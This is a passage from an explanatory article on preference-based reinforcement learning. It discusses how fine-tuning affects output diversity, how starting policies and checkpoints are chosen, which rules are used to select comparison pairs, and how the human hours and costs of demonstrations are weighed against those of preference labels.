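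Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test, while 83% remained on a test of following detailed instructions. Users want fewer mistakes, but mistakes make some pairs easy to judge. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model was right 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%. If the two answers in a pair succeed or fail independently, exactly one is right in 49% of the pretrained model's pairs and only 13% of the finished model's.

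Other research also suggests that fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who found that, on reasoning problems, fine-tuning made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed the loss of variety across several models. They attribute it to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and losing earlier knowledge. Their modified training loss, TOFU, addresses both causes, and it increased variety while keeping quality high.

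However, fine-tuning doesn't always make a model too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the people whose answers they were learning to reproduce. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split evenly between two answers, $C$ is 0.5. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, $C$ is 0.82, so its answers match each other 1.64 times as often as people's do. On three large social surveys, three of the four models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. With enough fine-tuning on real responses, all four came close to 1. For solutions to programming problems, the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches. Some models' solutions were too uniform at first and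 others' were too varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the two values of $C$ differ by at most the square root of the divergence from the human distribution to the model's. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, they differ by at most 0.1.

These results are consistent with each other if fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's outputs closer to that of its examples. Examples from several thousand survey respondents vary more than examples from two language models of similar origin, and a model that imitates the narrower set well will have narrow outputs too. A researcher can therefore anticipate part of the problem by asking how many different people or models produced the demonstrations, and whether they did the task in different ways.

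### Choosing a checkpoint by its behaviour

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *HaPRL* that training loss, though the software already reports it, was a poor guide to choosing a starting checkpoint. Their agent answers questions about large images by cropping and enlarging parts of them, up to six times per question. It first learned to do this from about 6,000 recorded searches. Checkpoints with lower loss often cropped the same region again and again, or got stuck in loops of trying to recover.

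The loss measures how well the policy predicts each recorded step from the ones before it. It doesn't test how the policy does when it follows its own earlier steps, and small mistakes can build up there, as they did for the cloned Atari agents. Overconfidence may add to the problem. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of language models in which a low loss could be followed by worse results after further training.

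Chen and colleagues instead ran each checkpoint on 20 prompts held out of training. They recorded how often it gave an answer, how often its crops were valid, how often it ran on too long, and its average response length. This check takes little effort and catches gross failures, but seeing no failures in 20 samples doesn't rule out a failure rate as high as 14%.

They also compared two ways of training the starting policy. The unmodified model, without the cropping tool, averaged 40.1% on six benchmarks.

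| Training on recorded searches | Before reinforcement learning | After rewards for correct answers | After rewards that also scored the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passes over filtered recordings | 31.4% | 34.0% | 44.3% |
| Two passes over all the recordings | 39.8% | 43.2% | 49.0% |

The lighter training gave a better start, and the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning with either reward. The two procedures differ in more than the number of passes, so we can't say which difference helped. A language model provided the rewards by scoring each search, using a record of how a person had searched the same image. Nobody answered a preference query, so the experiment shows that the starting checkpoint affects later training but doesn't test whether it makes comparisons easier.

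A benchmark score can also mislead. On the hardest questions, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, but the judged quality of the searches that led to correct answers fell from 72 to 66 out of 100. A person comparing the searches might have noticed the decline.

For preference queries, a researcher should also take several samples from each prompt or starting position, because one sample can't show whether the policy does the same thing every time. Four samples from each of 20 prompts give six possible pairs per prompt, or 120 in total. The researcher can check these for loops, unusable output, near-copies and missing events, then run the human pilot only on checkpoints that pass.

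### Actions that cloning leaves out

Careful selection can't help if every checkpoint lacks the same useful action, which can happen with cloning. Suppose a demonstrator usually opens a drawer by its handle but pulls the edge one time in ten. There is a 35% chance that ten recorded openings will include no edge pulls.

When the agent has a fixed list of actions, plain cloning gives each action its share of the recordings. If the recordings visit situation $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, and the demonstrator takes action $a$ on $n(s,a)$ of those visits, then

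$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

The clone gives zero probability to any action missing from the recordings. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that in some tasks, with too few demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that the clone's remaining actions can't combine into near-optimal behaviour. When that happens, running the clone doesn't provide the information needed to find such behaviour, however many times it is run, and the same problem applies to preference queries.

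Making the policy act at random now and then becomes a less efficient remedy as the demonstrations improve. A clone of many demonstrations makes few mistakes, so random actions must be very rare to avoid spoiling its performance, and the clone then very rarely tries the omitted actions.

Posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC) adds variety mainly where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. If every way of acting is equally plausible before seeing the recordings, and there are $A$ possible actions, the best estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour afterwards is

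$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

If four actions appear 7, 3, 0 and 0 times, plain cloning gives them probabilities of 70%, 30%, 0% and 0%, while this estimate gives 57%, 29%, 7% and 7%. With 1,000 recorded visits in the same proportions, each missing action gets only 0.1%, because its absence is then probably not due to chance. PostBC mixes a small share of a slightly adjusted version of this estimate into the clone. The mixture provably performs about as well as the clone and gives a reasonable chance to every action the demonstrator might take.

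Robot movements don't come from a fixed list, so the practical version estimates uncertainty by training many small networks to predict the demonstrator's movement, each on a different random resampling of the recordings. Where their predictions disagree, it adds more noise to the recorded movements. The policy then learns from these altered recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. After cloning, the robot attempted each task 1,000 or 2,000 times while a program recorded success or failure. They used these attempts to train a network that estimates the value of each movement. In the final test, the policy proposed several movements at every step, and the robot made the one with the highest estimated value.

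| Starting policy | Success after cloning | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| PostBC | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies started out almost equally good but had very different potential, and a test of initial performance would not have shown this. The gains were smaller on three other simulated tasks. On a real arm with ten demonstrations, after 100 attempts at putting corn in a pot, the plain clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 and the PostBC policy from 7 to 13.

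These improvements came from automatic success signals rather than human preferences. In another experiment, the researchers used different policies to gather the attempts and to propose movements in the final test. Gathering attempts with the plain clone worked just as well as gathering them with PostBC (83% success, compared with 81%), as long as PostBC proposed the final movements. PostBC therefore helped by offering better options to choose from rather than by supplying better training data. Preference queries use the starting policy's clips to train the reward model, so it remains to be shown that PostBC would help there. Some of its variations may also look like mere wobbling to a person.

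### Rules for choosing pairs

Once a policy has produced some clips, software has to choose which ones to pair. The simplest rule is to draw them at random. Many other rules use several reward models, each trained from different random weights, to predict how a person will answer. The invented predictions below are two reward models' probabilities that the person will prefer the first clip.

| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement | Average entropy | Information gain |
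|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical clips | 50%, 50% | 0 points | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One clip clearly better | 95%, 95% | 0 points | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| Moderately different predictions | 73%, 27% | 46 points | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Opposite, confident predictions | 95%, 5% | 90 points | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Choosing by average entropy selects the nearly identical clips, because both models give each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred. That pair is the hardest for a person to judge and the least useful for the reward model. Disagreement and information gain both select the last pair, because the models predict different answers and the person's choice will show which model is wrong.

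DemPref's original selection rule has a weakness similar to that of entropy. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a robot using the rule to learn how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second, could ask someone to compare 4.9 and 5.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

Their participants found information-gain queries easier and, in the two simulated tasks, significantly preferred the final behaviour learned from them, so the easier queries didn't make learning worse. Before starting, everyone had ranked a list of features described in plain language, which may have made their answers more consistent. In simulation, information gain reduced wrong answers most clearly in the early queries, though it was only slightly better at this than choosing queries at random.

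Those experiments used a short list of features chosen by a designer, so if two plausible sets of preferences led to opposite, confident predictions, the clips had to differ clearly in some feature. This isn't guaranteed with a deep reward model. Before the first answers, its predictions depend largely on random weights, and two models can disagree strongly about clips that look the same to a person. Hejna and Sadigh's users ran into this problem when they judged pairs chosen for disagreement. Random pairs are therefore a sensible default for the first batch, perhaps after removing near-copies.

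The rules considered so far also do not account for whether the agent still behaves as it does in the clips. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a square to a goal. They found that choosing clips at random or by disagreement often turned up old ones from places the agent no longer visited. Answers about those clips could improve the reward model overall without helping the agent with its next steps.

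Hu and colleagues instead drew random pairs from recent episodes, usually the last ten, and took half of the policy's training steps from those episodes too. Their method beat PEBBLE and SURF on six movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks, but it did worse when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the agent's whole history. A scripted teacher answered every query, though. People might find recent clips harder to tell apart than a mixture of old and new ones, because recent clips come from similar versions of one policy. Even with automatic answers, the benefit of recent clips isn't settled, because Eberhard and colleagues (2022) found that choosing by disagreement did better than choosing by recency alone.

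This rule changes almost nothing for the first batch. PEBBLE's exploration phase lasts about ten episodes in the walking tasks, so the ten most recent episodes are nearly all the episodes available.

The starting policy limits which clips any of these rules can select. Bıyık and colleagues chose from 500,000 pairs generated with random actions, which was enough to cover their fairly simple tasks. If one clip in 10,000 shows a successful grasp, a pool of 1,000 clips has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a pool of 100,000 should contain about ten. Enlarging the pool takes computing time but no human time, as long as software can recognise the rare clips, but it doesn't help if the policy never grasps anything.

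### Adding variety to the first pairs

A simple remedy is to draw clips from several checkpoints, much as Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from different policies and human writers. If each policy has its own habit, half of all random pairs will show two different habits with two policies, and three quarters will with four. The checkpoints need to behave differently, so policies trained on different people's demonstrations are probably more useful than neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

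Mixing checkpoints may teach the reward model to recognise a checkpoint instead of good behaviour. If the best checkpoint also writes the longest answers, for example, the model may reward length. Clips from a much weaker checkpoint also use up human judgements on behaviour that the agent may soon abandon. Showing some pairs from within each checkpoint helps with the first problem, since people then compare answers of similar style.

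A language model can also sample at a higher temperature $T$, which changes each token's probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 70%, 22% and 7%. Raising the temperature requires no extra training, but it makes bad choices more likely along with good alternatives, and the errors add up. If one token in 1,000 is a serious mistake, about 10% of 100-token answers contain at least one, and if one in 100 is, about 63% do. Karouzos and colleagues also cite research that found temperature can't restore variety lost in training. Similarly, more random movement makes robot clips different without necessarily making them easier to compare. Arumugam and colleagues instead removed randomness so that trainers could follow what their agent was doing.

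Including a demonstration in each pair, as in the DemPref variant, can show people an event that the agent never reaches. This works best when the outcome is uncertain. If the reward model already gives the demonstration a 99% chance of winning, the answer supplies at most 0.08 bits of information on average. Someone also has to record the demonstrations. A person should judge the pairs, because always preferring the demonstration can penalise better strategies, as it did in Breakout. Using a few such pairs at the start, mixed with ordinary ones, would limit these drawbacks.

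Researchers can also restore variety during training. Springer, Advani and colleagues pretrained models on documents paired with descriptions of their content (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, 2026). After fine-tuning, the model can first sample a description and then write an answer to match it. This cut the loss of diversity to as little as a sixth of that from ordinary fine-tuning, but it requires changing the pretraining, which most projects can't afford. Fine-tuning on examples from more sources is easier.

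Finally, a project can keep the first batch small and save more of its queries for later rounds, when the policy has moved away from its worst behaviour. This requires people to be available after each period of training. Later rounds may also add little variety, since training on preferences can narrow a policy further, as it did with Instruct. If a missing action hasn't appeared after a round or two, having someone demonstrate it is better than continuing to ask about clips that don't contain it.

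## Counting the human hours

Demonstrations also take human time, often from people who are more skilled and better paid than those who answer queries. To find out whether a better starting policy saves work overall, a researcher has to count the hours spent on both demonstrations and queries.

The total is

$$H = D + \frac{K\,t}{3600\,(1-u)} + P + C$$

Here $D$ is the hours spent on demonstrations, including failed attempts. $K$ is the number of usable answers the project needs, $t$ is the seconds labellers spend on each pair, and $u$ is the share of pairs they discard because they can't tell which is better. $P$ is the time needed to train the labellers, and $C$ is the time needed to check their work.

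Discarded pairs can greatly increase the hours needed. Suppose a project needs 1,000 usable answers at five seconds per pair. That takes 1.4 hours if people can answer every pair, 2.8 hours if they discard half and 6.9 hours if they discard 80%. The last two estimates may be too low, because people probably look longer at a pair before giving up on it. "Equal" answers count as usable, but the reward model learns little from a batch full of them, so the project needs a larger $K$.

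Training and checking are easy to underestimate. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid crowd workers to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, which is a simpler job than comparing two samples. Only 52% of the money went to the main round of labelling, while 23% went to a test and a pilot, and 25% to the recruitment platform's fee.

Computing and simulation time belong in a separate column, because nobody has to watch. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the computing and human costs for an Atari game. A day of training on a rented machine cost about \$25, and 5,000 answers took about five hours, or \$36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of answers would have saved \$18 out of \$61. They concluded that further savings in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns, though this is much less true when the people answering are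 experts.

### Q\*bert by the clock

Ibarz and colleagues converted their Atari experiments into hours by assuming that people label 750 pairs an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, and play at 15 recorded steps a second. At that speed, the demonstrations took between 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The totals for three ways of training on Q\*bert are:

| Training | Demonstrating | Labelling | Total |
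|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 labels, no demonstrations | 0 | 9.1 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 3,400 labels, no demonstrations | 0 | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 1,133 labels and demonstrations | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.9 hours |

The agent in the last row scored higher than the one in the first, with 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1. However, the first row is a weak baseline. Without demonstrations, agents with 3,400 labels averaged 7,800 points and agents with 6,800 labels averaged only 5,800, presumably because results varied so much between runs. If the agent with demonstrations also matched the 7,800, a fairer estimate of the saving is 1.6 hours instead of 6.2.

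Ibarz and colleagues made the same conversion for all nine games, compared the best score for a given number of hours with and without demonstrations, and found that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach the same performance. They also put the games on a common scale, from the score of a random policy to the best score in any of their experiments. On this scale, the worst game's score with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels was higher than the median game's score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

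"Typically" covers very different cases. In Enduro, the expert's 47 minutes of play made the agent worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents without demonstrations made no progress with any number of labels the researchers tried, so there is no ratio to calculate.

The hours are also estimates, because a scripted teacher gave most of the answers instantly. The contractors answered queries only for agents that had started from demonstrations, so no experiment measured how much human labelling the demonstrations saved.

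The count also leaves out some of the work. The demonstrator was an expert game tester, and the 1.4 hours include neither the time it took to become that good nor any attempts the researchers didn't keep. The labelling time leaves out waiting. The contractors received new clips about every six hours, so a full run needed someone to be available for about 42 sessions over ten days, with an average of 12 minutes' work in each.

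Irregular labelling can also make the answers less useful. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors' uneven pace had concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. They attributed one simulated robot's uneven progress to a contractor who didn't keep to the usual schedule.

### When the learning algorithm changes too

Comparing the human hours that two projects used can show the value of a starting policy only if both projects had the same task. Even then, the learning algorithm may account for the difference.

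Q\*bert shows how large this effect can be. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on the game without demonstrations, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Their agents averaged about 13,000 points with 5,500 scripted answers, or 7.3 hours at the same rate. That is more than twice what Ibarz and colleagues got from 6,800 answers without demonstrations, and close to the 14,000 they got by adding demonstrations and automatic labels to the 6,800 answers. If Christiano and colleagues' algorithm had been the baseline, demonstrations might have seemed hardly worth recording for this game. But in Enduro that algorithm scored nothing and the one Ibarz and colleagues used scored 1,600, so neither is better in general.

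The same problem affects PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues' backflip needed 850 fewer answers, but they changed the learning algorithm as well as the starting policy, so we can't enter that reduction in the formula as hours saved by exploration.

### Writing summaries or comparing them

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made a cleaner comparison in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. The same trained labellers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and the researchers timed both jobs.

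For a passage of about 600 tokens, a labeller needed 2.5 minutes to read the text, and then four minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took four. The researchers usually showed three summaries of the same passage and asked about all three pairs, so that labellers didn't have to read a new passage for each comparison. This reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

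The three answers aren't fully independent, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C. Three summaries have only six possible rankings, so the answers can supply at most 2.58 bits instead of 3. That is still far more information per minute than a single comparison provides.

The researchers then trained a model with 6 billion parameters on different mixtures. The hours below follow from the measured times:

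| Training data | Human hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | |
| 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 692 | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

When the model had already trained on 5,000 demonstrations, a comparison was about as useful as a further demonstration. Between 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations, a comparison was far more useful. Comparisons were already more useful per hour at 5,000, because 150 hours of comparing improved the model about as much as another 542 hours of writing. Comparisons did this well even though each answer carries at most one bit of information, while a written summary may carry thousands.

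This is some of the best evidence on human hours, because people did all the work and the same labellers supplied both kinds of data. However, the training methods differed: the model imitated the demonstrations but learned from the comparisons by reinforcement learning. The smallest set contained 5,000 demonstrations, so comparisons may have become the better use of time well before that point. The measured times exclude the labellers' extensive training and the time a second labeller spent reviewing their work, often in detail.

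Comparing saves less time when people need a long time to understand the material. Wu and colleagues found that a labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and just over an hour more to write the summary. Comparing two summaries of the book would hardly be quicker than writing one, unless the same reader compared many summaries. Splitting the book into passages made each task more than 50 times shorter.

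### How many demonstrations are enough

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) looked at smaller amounts of data. They trained language models on between 100 and 20,000 examples in four tasks and varied the split between demonstrations and preferences. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures contained mostly preferences. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

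Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in school mathematics, where the pretrained model often gave an answer with no reasoning. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations largely fixed this and improved results by 15 to 20% on tests of this kind.

The preferences in these experiments came from existing datasets or from GPT-4o and were between answers written by other models, so the starting policy couldn't affect how hard the pairs were to judge. The results show how a few demonstrations can make later training more effective. Any time saved by easier queries would be an additional benefit.

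Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the assumed price of a demonstration from a fifth of the price of a preference to ten times that price. At most of these prices, it was best to start with some demonstrations and then spend more on preferences. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) adds that the exact split matters less as demonstrations become more expensive.

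### Prices in 2025 and 2026

For ordinary text, writing an example and judging a preference can cost about the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a written example and \$0.67 for a preference, though these come from 2021 and 2024. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate that commissioning a human preference sample costs about \$1.30 in annotator pay alone, based on an earlier project that spent at least \$60,000 on roughly 40,000 samples.

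Judging expert work takes hundreds of times longer. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared finished work from their own occupations. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review the results. Judging was therefore 3.7 times as fast as doing the task, which is close to the ratio for short book passages. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even answers that take this long are quite noisy.

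Hourly rates vary widely. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an average of \$86 at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI systems. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed advertised rates for three professions from Bloomberg. Multiplying these rates by GDPval's average times gives a rough idea of what one item would cost:

| Expert | Hourly rate | One demonstration | One comparison |
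|---|---|---|---|
| Average at Mercor | \$86 | \$579 | \$156 |
| Software engineer | Up to \$120 | Up to \$808 | Up to \$218 |
| Condensed matter physicist | \$170 | \$1,145 | \$309 |
| Civil rights attorney | \$400 | \$2,693 | \$727 |

A real project should use its own times, because GDPval's tasks come from many occupations. It should also ask for several quotes. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 was \$300 an hour on one platform and \$24 on another, both for jobs open to US residents.

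At such prices, many developers have a language model write and judge the pairs instead. Banerjee and colleagues did this for one to two cents per pair. When they spent the same amount on AI-made and human data, the AI-made data always did as well or better. On helpfulness, human data did better for two of three models, but only after the researchers had spent \$13,000. On summarising, human data never did as well. A language model also judged these results, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. Using a language model saves human hours by not asking people, so it doesn't help a project that needs to find out what people prefer.

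### When a start pays for itself

A starting policy is worth its cost if it saves more labelling hours than it takes to produce. Write $S$ for the human hours needed to produce the start, and use 0 for values without it and 1 for values with it. If training and checking the labellers takes equally long either way, the start pays when

$$\frac{K_0\,t_0}{1-u_0} - \frac{K_1\,t_1}{1-u_1} > 3600\,S$$

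A better start can reduce the number of answers needed, the share of pairs discarded or the time per pair. It can also increase the time per pair, because people can dismiss two pages of gibberish in seconds but may need several minutes to compare two sensible ones.

In Q\*bert, the 1.4 hours of demonstrations took as long as about 1,050 labels, and the agent with demonstrations needed 5,667 fewer labels than the one without them. The demonstrations therefore saved more than five times the human time they took. If the fair comparison is with the 3,400-label agent, they saved about twice the time they took.

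The answer can change when the hours are converted to money, because the expert and the labellers may be paid different rates. The demonstrations saved 7.6 hours of labelling, so they were worth buying only if the expert earned less than 5.4 times the labellers' hourly rate. If labellers earn \$15 an hour and the expert \$120, the demonstrations save \$113 and cost \$168. A single game of Q\*bert takes about 17 minutes, so recording one would cost only \$34. Since Ibarz and colleagues found that a fifth of the demonstrations brought a significant improvement, it would have been sensible to record one game first.

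Before the project begins, a pilot can measure $t$ and $u$ for each possible start, but nobody knows how many answers the agent will need. The researcher can still work out how many answers a start must save to make up for the time it takes. Suppose 20 demonstrations on a robot arm take an hour, including failed attempts and putting objects back, and people need 45 seconds to compare two attempts. The demonstrations then have to save 80 answers. That is only 4% of a project planned around 2,000 answers, so the demonstrations are probably worth making. In a project with 100 answers, they would have to replace most of the queries. They might, since a few demonstrations can sometimes teach a simple task by themselves, but then the researcher may not need preference queries at all.

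By the same rule, spending another hour recording demonstrations is worthwhile only if it saves more than an hour of comparisons. For the book passages, the hours spent on demonstrations 5,001 to 10,000 saved far fewer hours of comparisons than they took.

### Free demonstrations and impossible ones

If demonstrations already exist, $S$ includes only the time to find, filter and check them. Stiennon and colleagues had over 120,000 summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Labellers would have needed about 13,000 hours to write that many at 6.5 minutes each. Even a small improvement in the first queries would justify a few days of filtering.

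Free demonstrations may be poor, though. Wu and colleagues remark that the Reddit summaries often weren't good. The answers that people prefer in comparisons can also serve as demonstrations at no extra cost, and Banerjee and colleagues used them this way before training on the preferences themselves. But small amounts of human data made one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, worse at summarising. A judge preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human samples, which would have cost about \$300. It took about 6,000 samples, or \$7,800, to get back to the starting level. A model trained on existing data therefore needs to be compared with the original model before the data is counted as a saving.

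If nobody can perform the task, buying more human time doesn't help, and the agent needs one of the other kinds of start. Exploration in a simulator takes almost no human time, so it reduces the total hours if it saves even a few answers. An hour on the 2017 machine cost about as much as 130 answers from people paid the minimum wage, or less than a minute of a \$120-an-hour engineer's time. On a real robot, somebody also has to supervise the exploration, and $S$ should include those hours.

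Some starts without demonstrations still take human time. Rahtz and colleagues spent about an hour building four simple behaviours for a spacecraft that people could hardly control. At five seconds per answer, people could have answered 720 ordinary queries in that hour. Those queries could have taught the agent to land only if some of the clips had shown a landing. If the agent never produces the behaviour that matters, as in Montezuma's Revenge, $K_0$ has no finite value, and the project needs a different start, even if that start takes almost all the human time available.
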